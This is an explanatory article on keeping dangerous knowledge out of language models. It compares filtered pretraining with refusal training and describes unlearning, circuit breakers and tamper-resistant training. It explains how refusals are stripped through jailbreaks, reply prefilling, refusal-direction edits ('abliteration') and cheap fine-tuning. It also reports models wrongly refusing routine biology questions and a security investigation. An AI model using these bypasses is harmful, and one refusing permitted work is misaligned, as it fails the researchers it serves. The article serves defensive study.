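# Ignorance and trained refusal as safeguards against jailbreaks and weight tampering

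## Two ways to keep a model from giving dangerous help

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes an answer, an essay or software by picking tokens one after another. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, so the models learn a good deal of science. Some of that science could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

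Developers have two broad ways to keep a model from giving dangerous help. They can leave the knowledge in the model and train it to decline when someone asks, which is called trained refusal. Or they can keep the relevant writing out of the training data, so that the model learns the subject only weakly or not at all, which is called ignorance. Refusal is the usual choice, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls it the primary safeguard against misuse. Some large developers have also mentioned filtering their training data, but with few details.

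The choice matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can monitor what users ask and fix a safeguard that fails if the model stays on its own servers, but not once the model is on other people's machines.

### What training puts into a model

A model starts as billions of numbers, its weights, set at random. In pretraining, a training program runs hundreds of billions of tokens of text through the model, compares the model's guess at each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights so that the right token would have scored a little higher. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models from scratch to compare them. They used 550 billion tokens for each model of 6.9 billion weights, and one run took 128 specialised processors about five days.

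A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the same weights with much less material, chosen to shape behaviours such as following instructions, holding a conversation and declining certain requests. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning, and anyone with access to the weights and some computing power can do it.

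Once training ends, the model runs without its training text, using only a set of numbers, called weights, that make some continuations more likely than others. A fact is "in the weights" if the model can state it without being given a document that contains it. No line in the weights file holds the fact, so a developer cannot simply look it up and delete it.

Knowledge can also reach a model through the prompt, the text that a user types or pastes in. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which the user includes a few worked examples in the prompt and the model follows their pattern. This is called in-context learning, although the weights do not change and the effect disappears when the examples are removed from the prompt.

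### A model that will not and a model that cannot

A harmless pair of models illustrates the contrast. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on text from today's web. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* listing offers the twin for controlled comparisons between old and new training text.

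Suppose the twin's developers had post-trained it to decline every request for code, which they did not do. If a user then asked each model for a short program in Python, a programming language created decades after 1930, neither would provide one. The twin would refuse even though its training text included code, while talkie would fail because its training text contains nothing about digital computers. To the user, the two failures might look much alike.

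The two behave differently when the user persists. The twin would retain whatever it had learned about Python, so a request in a form its developers had not foreseen might get it to write a working program. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. No rewording will get Python out of talkie, because it has not learned any.

This kind of ignorance is seldom complete. Levine and colleagues tried to filter later material out of their collection, but some slipped through. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his New Deal laws, and the current version has learned some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. A modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library record can let such facts in.

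### Three kinds of attacker

How much protection either safeguard gives depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who can only send prompts has the least access. Many companies also sell fine-tuning, which gives customers more. The customer supplies training material, and the company adjusts a copy of the model but keeps the weights. An attacker who has the weights, either because the developer published them or because they leaked, has the most access.

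| Attacker | What the attacker can do | Safeguards the attacker can touch | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | Reword requests; add examples or documents to the prompt | Trained refusal, through jailbreaks; the provider's filters, by slipping past them | The weights, the monitoring and the user's account |
| Fine-tunes through a provider | All of the above, and choose material for further training | Trained refusal and any suppression of knowledge; ignorance, by teaching the missing subject | Checks on the training material; safeguards that the provider adds before serving the result |
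| Holds the weights | Run, retrain or alter the model in private | Everything built into the model; outside filters no longer apply | Nothing, beyond what the model never learned |

In the table, suppression means any method that makes knowledge hard to elicit after pretraining. Weight tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activations while it runs, to undo a safeguard. For the middle case, Li and colleagues proposed that a provider remove hazardous knowledge after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes back into service, so that the customer cannot alter the final version. They also suggested that providers give vetted users, such as virologists and security testers, a version with its full abilities. A developer who publishes weights gives up both options.

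Some people who undo a safeguard have no wish to. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own harmless documents can wear away the model's refusals by accident, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post points out. (EleutherAI is the non-profit research group behind the study of the same name, which it carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.)

### The case for ignorance, and the main doubt

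The argument for leaving knowledge out, instead of training a model to withhold it, runs as follows.

1. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.
2. An attacker can cheaply elicit knowledge that is in the weights.
3. An attacker who wants knowledge that is absent from the weights has to teach it to the model.
4. Teaching it is costly.
5. So dangerous help costs an attacker more to get from an ignorant model than from one that refuses.

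Li and colleagues ran a small experiment that illustrates the claim about refusal. They altered one biology question and one computer-security question until Yi-34B, a Chinese open-weight model, refused to answer. An automated search for prompts then got the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps. Nobody had changed the weights, so the answers must have been in the model when it refused. Two questions are too few to establish the claim, but plenty of other work on jailbreaks supports it.

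O'Brien and colleagues surveyed earlier attempts to make safeguards survive weight tampering and concluded that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of text.) As a possible explanation, they quote a suggestion from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact beneath it.

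EleutherAI argues that ignorance should work better than trained refusal because a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomber, even if it never refuses a question. Talkie similarly doesn't know Python. If its owner removed all of its post-training, they would still have to find a body of code and train the model on it.

The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to teach a model what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues expect the bottleneck to be good training text rather than computing power, since anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. As a sign of what such text might cost, they cite the more than $200,000 that Li and colleagues spent on their project. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues report that figure as the cost of developing 4,157 exam questions, whereas O'Brien and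 colleagues fine-tuned on published biology papers. Text on dangerous methods may well be harder to assemble than either, and O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of assembling it relates to its effect. EleutherAI hopes only that a model's ignorance will hold off attackers who are short of data, and does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good material.

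The main doubt about the argument concerns its claim that a model must be taught the knowledge it lacks, because that knowledge could perhaps be supplied as text instead. A user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt, and many current systems can search the web and read what they find, so a model may be able to give help that its weights alone could not supply. Talkie shows this on a small scale. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions into its prompt and gave it problems from a standard programming test, with a hundred tries at each, and it solved some. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a single plus sign to a minus.

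The small model trained on 1930s text may be a poor guide to a large one that knows all of chemistry except a few branches. Every correct program it wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt, and the models with modern training did far better. Python is also a whole skill, and an attacker who lacks a skill is in a different position from one who lacks a single fact.

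### Measuring knowledge by proxy

To compare the two safeguards, researchers need to measure what a model knows about making weapons, but a public test of that knowledge would itself partly serve as a manual. Li and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export rules. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, is now commonly used to evaluate both kinds of safeguard.

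To check whether their public biology questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on both sets, before and after applying a method that suppresses hazardous knowledge, and found similar scores on the two sets each time. This is good evidence for the proxy, though it covers only two models, one method and questions from the same group of writers.

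Each WMDP question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a plan. The questions also don't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment or carry out a long task with tools.

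A more awkward flaw of the multiple-choice format is that people can often pick the right answer by its length, without knowing the subject. Question writers tend to include qualifications in the right answer and keep the wrong ones short. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they gave three large models the four answers without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

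They built two stricter subsets in response. For one, called Robust, they removed every question that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone. This removed 405 of the 1,273 questions and left 868. Three models guessing independently at random would all have been right on about 20. The filter probably removed some sound questions too, since a model that knows enough biology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

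The other subset, Verified Cloze, gives the model only the question, without the answer choices. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, correct for length, and count the most likely one as its reply. This format excludes questions that make no sense without the choices, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which leaves 1,076 questions.

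The difference to the results is large. O'Brien and colleagues compared a model trained on unfiltered text with one whose training text they had strictly filtered for biothreat material:

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 that models can answer from the choices alone | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Robust subset | 43.2% | 34.7% |
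| Verified Cloze subset | 36.3% | 24.4% |

On the full set, the filtered model appears to have kept a fair amount of biology, yet it scores worse than the rule of always picking the longest answer, which needs no biology. When it isn't shown the answer choices, it does no better than guessing. To rule out a lack of exam practice as the cause, the researchers trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the Robust subset, and the gap between them remained.

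Even a clean exam can't show whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because something keeps the knowledge from coming out. Li and colleagues raised this problem with their own suppression method. To look for remaining knowledge, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance. A tougher check is to attack the model by fine-tuning it on the missing subject and measuring how much training it needs to match the score of a model that learned the subject in the first place. That amount is called the relearning cost, and a very small one suggests that the knowledge was there all along.

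## How trained refusal works and why it comes off

A pretrained model has no habit of refusing until developers train it to refuse in post-training. By the time it learns to decline a question about a toxin, it has already learned whatever its pretraining text contained about that toxin.

### From example refusals to preferences

Refusal training usually starts with demonstrations. The developer gathers prompts and pairs the harmless ones with useful answers and the harmful ones with short refusals. The model then trains on these replies much as it trained on web pages. The harmless prompts keep it from learning to refuse everything. The big companies employ large numbers of people to teach models when and how to refuse, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026.

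Next, in preference training, reviewers compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate model to predict the reviewers' choices, then adjusts the main model until its replies score well with the separate model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate model and trains the main model directly on the marked pairs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) lists both among the standard ways to teach refusal.

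DPO is simple enough to write down. Take a harmful prompt *x*, a refusal *y⁺* and a harmful answer *y⁻*. Let *p* be the probability that the model now gives to a reply, and *p₀* the probability it gave before preference training began. The training program tries to lower this quantity, the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

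Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer picks. At the start *p* equals *p₀*, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with β set to 1 the expression inside σ rises to about 1.39, σ gives 0.8 and the loss drops to about 0.22. The pressure on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so training slows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

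The formula compares the odds of two replies to each prompt in the training set, and doesn't measure what the model knows. Training can improve the odds with a small change to how replies begin. Erasing the model's knowledge of the chemistry behind the harmful answer would also improve them, but it would take a much larger change. At the same time, the developer is training the model to keep answering harmless questions about chemistry.

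### The wrapper

In 2023, Jain and colleagues were among the first to study what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. They mostly used small models and artificial tasks, so that they could inspect the model's workings and tell whether an ability was gone or had only stopped showing. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability. It usually added a small transformation on top, the "wrapper" in the suggestion O'Brien and colleagues quote, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought the old ability back.

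That early result came from toy models, but later work suggests that it mostly carries over to large ones. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* that an adversary could disable the model's refusals without harming its capabilities. Kuo and colleagues, reviewing studies from 2023 and 2024, note that attackers who fine-tune a model are often just removing refusal, since the model already has much of the harmful knowledge they want.

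*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, gives two cases from those years of how little it cost to undo safety training. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model that its owner was still hosting. On an open model with 70 billion weights, less than $200 of computing on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate to about 1%.

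The wrapper comparison has limits, though. The same article reports that removal is uncertain at the largest scale and that in many cases the stripped model performs worse than the original. Removing refusal would not harm performance if it were entirely separate from the model's other abilities. OpenAI's team, which had skilled staff and plenty of computing power, avoided this damage, but a hobbyist may not.

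### Where refusal gives way

Post-training teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims sometimes conflict. Tech Against Terrorism, the British non-profit whose benchmark the West Point article describes, graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models. Its testers asked each question once, with no jailbreak or follow-up. When they kept the technical content of a request the same and changed only the stated purpose, from openly harmful to research, the share of requests that the models helped with rose from 17% to 42%. The group later tested more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) reports that one open-weight model in that work helped more than seven times as often when the user claimed to be a researcher rather than a terrorist. Some researchers do need such answers, but the model's decision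 depends on a claim it cannot check.

Refusal training is also weak because it covers less than pretraining does. Pretraining takes in nearly every subject and style of writing on the web, while the refusal examples cover only what the developer thought to include. The NPR report mentions that users have got chatbots to answer harmful requests by writing them in verse. In Tech Against Terrorism's first run, the models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives, a subject any developer would think of, but helped with roughly two-thirds of the requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

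The best recent models do somewhat better with disguised requests. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of laboratory-biology problems for AI agents, included one task whose harmful purpose the testers had hidden. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic identified that the work could serve harmful ends and refused it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, seldom refused anything in the set. A single disguised task is weak evidence, though, and frontier models missed many of the concealed threats in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent.

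Refusals also tend to depend on the first few words of a reply. A model learns in pretraining that a text beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't" nearly always goes on to decline, so refusal training changes little after the opening. It is much less effective at teaching a model to stop halfway through a harmful answer. Anyone who controls how the reply begins, including anyone who runs a downloaded model, can therefore bypass some refusals without changing the weights.

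Kuo and colleagues measured a basic version of this on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In a model with 8 billion weights, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13% to 20% on one set of prompts and from 5% to 10% on another. In one with 3 billion weights, it rose from 16% to 37%. The effect is modest in the larger model, but the researchers expect more elaborate versions to work better. Tech Against Terrorism saw a related failure without any attack, in which 15% of the model's test replies contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by the requested content.

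The most damaging weakness of trained refusal is inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in safety-trained models depends on a single direction in those activations, meaning one particular combination of the numbers. When that combination is missing, the model tends to answer. This dependence makes refusal easy to disturb. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that an edit needing no training raised the 8-billion-weight Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 5–13%, depending on the prompts, to 85–97%.

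The researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a prompt as broken if any one of them worked, which makes the edit look stronger than any single attempt would be. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful, which doesn't test whether the content was correct. Even so, the original model had refused most of these prompts, and it could hardly have learned the answers from the edit, which taught it nothing. Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make refusal survive changes to the weights, cut the share of broken prompts a good deal in one version and only slightly in another.

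Kuo and colleagues also looked at why some refusals survived. They plotted the activations of an already edited Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, before and during its replies. Before it began to write, the activations for the two groups were easy to tell apart. As it wrote, the activations for the harmful prompts it answered moved towards the harmless group. It refused every harmful prompt whose activations stayed apart, but also several whose activations had moved. Their hypothesis is that refusal depends heavily on whether the model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. This seems likely enough, but the evidence so far is a plot of one small model.

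### How widely people remove it

For a few years, removing a model's refusals took specialist skill, but by 2026 free software could do it. Financial Times reporters used one such tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to their account in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (May 2026). A security executive told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

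People share the stripped models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for models, often under the label "abliterated", a blend of ablation and obliteration. The site listed over 6,000 such models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report that WXXI News carried. The developer of the tool that the Financial Times tried told the paper that people had made more than 3,500 stripped models with it since its release in 2025 and had downloaded those models 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and he has an interest in reporting large numbers.

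Later counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Tech Against Terrorism counted over 29,000 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) advertising a model as uncensored or without safeguards, but that count includes every method of removal, as well as untested claims. A year earlier, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the first large study of the practice, examined 8,608 repositories and described a growing number of altered models.

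Models labeled as stripped do lose most of their refusals. Tech Against Terrorism scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse terrorist requests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before it was stripped and about 3 afterward. In the group's first run, two stripped models helped with 89% and 100% of the requests.

RAND, the American research institute, reached a similar view of the cost. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an October 2026 interview that her team had tested several open-weight models and found tampering with their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". She gave no prices or times. Her team judged the models' abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, and she thinks many capable actors could get a highly capable model and remove its refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of August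 2026, estimates that fine-tuning attacks, a related threat, may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that resist thousands of steps.

A model's size offers some protection. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has trillions of weights and will not run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* treats this as a problem of logistics, because anyone with enough hardware could host a version with its refusal training stripped out and sell access to it. Targeted removal has already worked on Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion weights. It is not publicly known whether the newest and largest models resist it. The August survey found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. It found only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a fine-tuning attack before release.

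These counts don't measure harm. Security staff use models that don't refuse to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate a plot. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it tested. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is one small step in a biological attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release the agent.

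### What refusal does well, and what it costs

Refusal can be strong when the developer keeps the weights, because it then has to withstand only prompts, and fine-tuning if the company sells it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models on dangerous biology questions. The least cautious refused under 10% and the most cautious almost 100%, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. Filters that companies run around their hosted models may have raised those models' scores. But a model can refuse only as firmly as its developer trained it to. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security and dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often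 that SaferAI could not finish the security test on it.

Refusal can also depend on context, so a model that knows a field can help with one task in it and decline another. Missing knowledge limits a model regardless of context. On *ABC-Bench*, refusals were rare when the task was to program a laboratory robot and common in some models when it was to design DNA fragments. Developers want models to make this kind of distinction, but models don't always make it in the right place or to the right degree. Three Claude models each refused over half of the attempts at the fragment task, while another refused nothing in the whole set.

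A company that hosts its model can correct such errors for every user at once and can learn from misuse. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said it had banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Because the knowledge stays in the model, the developer can also give vetted users access to it, as Li and colleagues proposed. Guerra wants developers to define precisely who counts as a legitimate user and to give those people the most powerful tools, much as some research bodies manage access to human genome data. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the SecureBio comparison, proposes graded levels of risk with different access for different users, and notes that most current policies recognise only public and private access. Until that changes, a model has to apply the same refusals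 to a student, a virologist and an impostor, and refusals strict enough to stop the impostor will also stop some students and virologists.

Wrongful refusals already waste researchers' time. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked AI models about a laboratory method that removes human DNA from patient samples so that the microbes in them are easier to find (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). They wanted to know how the method works and why it works best in salty conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote a report that Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the subject well, graded at 75%. Four open-weight models also answered, some for a few cents, and received grades from 60% to 85%. Constantinides adds that Claude's sensitivity to biology has been erratic even within one release, and that in a single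 week Opus refused to explain basic terms and freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Quick, who knew the field, set the only question and graded the answers, so the grades are weak evidence of which model is better at biology. The refusal may not have come from training, though the effect on the person asking is the same. The notice on screen referred to safeguards that had flagged the session, and the two researchers blame Anthropic's classifier, a separate program that screens requests.

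Guardrails can also block legitimate work outside biology. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to help investigate. The models' guardrails flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* gives the best evidence on how much of this comes from the models themselves, because it examined the providers' filters and the models' own behaviour separately. The filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the models. The models still refused a substantial share of those, and refusals across the benchmark included a significant number of routine research tasks.

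## Unlearning and other attempts to suppress knowledge after training

A developer whose finished model contains dangerous knowledge could filter the training text and start again, but pretraining is expensive, and most people who work with a model did not choose its training data. It is cheaper to fine-tune the finished model so that it can no longer use the knowledge. Researchers first developed such methods, called unlearning, largely in response to privacy laws, to remove the influence of particular records from a model. Since 2024 they have also applied them to whole subjects, such as weapons-related biology.

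Refusal training changes how a model replies when it recognises a dangerous request. Suppression is meant to disable the model's use of the subject, so that an attacker who bypasses the refusal gets wrong answers or gibberish. Each suppression method therefore needs two collections of text, one covering the forget domain (the subject the model is meant to lack) and one covering the retain domain (everything it is meant to keep).

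### Scrambling the activations

The simplest approach runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant α sets how much the retain text counts. The first term has no lower bound, so training can always lower the total by making the model worse at predicting the forget text, even after the model has stopped producing sensible language on the subject.

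Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP test, aimed at the model's activations instead. Their first method, CUT, compared the activations for "You are a novice at" some dangerous subject with those for "You are an expert at" it, and used the difference as a direction in which to push the model whenever it read forget text. In April 2024 they replaced CUT with a simpler method that performed about as well, according to project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The new method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations towards a random direction. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its objective, which in slightly simpler notation is:

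$$L = \lVert a(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert a(x_r) - a_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here *a(x)* is the list of activations that a text *x* produces at one chosen layer of the model, and *a₀(x)* is the list it produced before unlearning began. The text *x_f* comes from the forget domain and *x_r* from the retain domain. The vector *u* is a random direction of length 1, *c* is a large number that multiplies it, and β is a weight. The first term is small when forget text produces the scaled random vector, which is meaningless to the later layers. The second is small when retain text produces the same activations as before. The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that the random vector stays the same throughout training. Since a random target worked about as well as the novice direction, most of the effect probably came from disrupting the activations, not from making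 the model resemble a beginner.

Li and colleagues reported these scores for CUT on two open-weight models. Random guessing scores 25% on every test in the table.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | General knowledge (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

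Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. One lowered the biology score by only six points and left the model almost unable to hold a conversation.

CUT did some damage that the general-knowledge average doesn't show. It left college biology and college computer science largely intact but removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget domain. One reason may be that the retain text came from Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts to use as retain text, but CUT worked better without them because training on material so close to the forget domain restored some of the removed knowledge.

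RMU is also hard to set up. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings either had no effect on Llama 3 8B or significantly harmed its general ability. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge share many of them. It proposes a more selective version.

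Li and colleagues thought that their method did more than hide the knowledge. Their classifier had found almost nothing in the activations, and an attack had also failed. The automated prompt search that broke Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics card. They tried the attack on one question from each subject.

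### Breaking the circuit

Several of the same researchers later developed circuit breaking, a related method that targets harmful output in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that jailbreaks take many forms, but all must get the model to produce harmful text. Disrupting the activations that accompany such text should therefore stop an attack regardless of the method used.

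RMU needs careful tuning of the constant *c*. Circuit breaking avoids it by requiring only that the new activations for harmful text be at right angles to the old ones:

$$L = c_s \max\left(0,\ \frac{a(x_h)\cdot a_0(x_h)}{\lVert a(x_h)\rVert\,\lVert a_0(x_h)\rVert}\right) + c_r\,\lVert a(x_r) - a_0(x_r)\rVert$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations for a harmful text *x_h*. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a text used to produce the activations (3, 4), then (4, −3) would bring the fraction to zero, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The maximum stops training from pushing the activations past a right angle, toward the opposite direction. The weights *c_s* and *c_r* change during training, from all the weight on the harmful text at the start to equal weight on the two terms by the end.

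If the harmful training text includes requests, a model that already refuses will decline them, and its activations will never reach the state that the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests, leaving only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the retain text so that the model would keep refusing.

Circuit breaking worked well against prompts. Across ten test conditions, one of them without an attack, it cut Llama 3 8B's average rate of harmful answers from 38% to 4%. When the attacker wrote the opening words of the reply, the rate fell from 85% to 3%. Scores for conversation and general ability dropped by less than 1%. Mistral 7B with circuit breaking gave harmful answers 10% of the time on average. A version of Mistral 7B without circuit breaking, which an earlier team had trained against one particular attack, did so 32% of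 the time and had lost much more of its conversational ability.

The hardest test in that set let the attacker alter the numbers into which a model converts its input, which requires access to the weights. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded about 10% of the time on Llama. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. He notes that this result may not carry over to more realistic attacks, but it suggests that the first test was too weak.

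### Training against the attacker

Another group of methods brings the attacker into the training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) has two sides. One looks for a small disturbance to the model's activations that will make it misbehave, and the other adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. In general form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, \delta; x)\right]$$

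The weights are θ, the disturbance is δ, and ε limits its size. The loss *L* is high when the model gives the unwanted answer to *x*. The inner maximization finds the worst disturbance allowed, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Disturbing activations directly is meant to bring out abilities that no prompt in the training set would elicit. O'Brien and colleagues added LAT to circuit breaking in some of their models, disturbing six layers and running four rounds of search per training step. The combination did about as well as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

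LAT disturbs the activations, but an attacker with the weights can retrain the whole model. Tampering attack resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore simulates the retraining. At each round, the training program copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would and measures how badly the copy then behaves. It adjusts the original weights to improve that result:

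$$L = \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

*A(θ)* denotes the weights after a simulated attack *A*, drawn from a collection of attacks. Kuo and colleagues used the DPO loss for *L_safe*, which is low when the model still prefers refusing after the attack. The retain loss keeps the model's performance and activations on harmless text close to what they were. TAR takes a lot of computation because every round includes a small fine-tuning run. Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, but a real attacker can continue for as long as they like.

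A 2025 method called SEAM tries to make the attack damage the attacker's own copy of the model. It uses the gradients of two losses, *g_h* for harmful text and *g_b* for harmless text. Each gradient is the direction of weight change that raises its loss fastest. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −η*g_h*, where η is a small number, and this changes the loss on harmless text by about −η(*g_b* · *g_h*). SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their product negative and the change in loss positive. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. The calculation holds for small steps from the released weights, but it is a much less reliable guide to the model's state after a thousand steps.

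### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover knowledge does not by itself show whether unlearning removed that knowledge or only hid it. Quick recovery could mean that the facts were still in the model or that the model learned them quickly from the fine-tuning data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that separates these two explanations.

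They begin with a definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer wants to remove that fact. The removal is complete if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after training and *U* the unlearning process. The information is gone if and only if

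$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

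Knowing when the Titanic sank doesn't help anyone work out when the Empire State Building opened. So if a model is retrained on some of the years it had unlearned and then gets the others right, it must have known those before the retraining. Unlearning had hidden all the years, and retraining on some of them made the rest accessible again.

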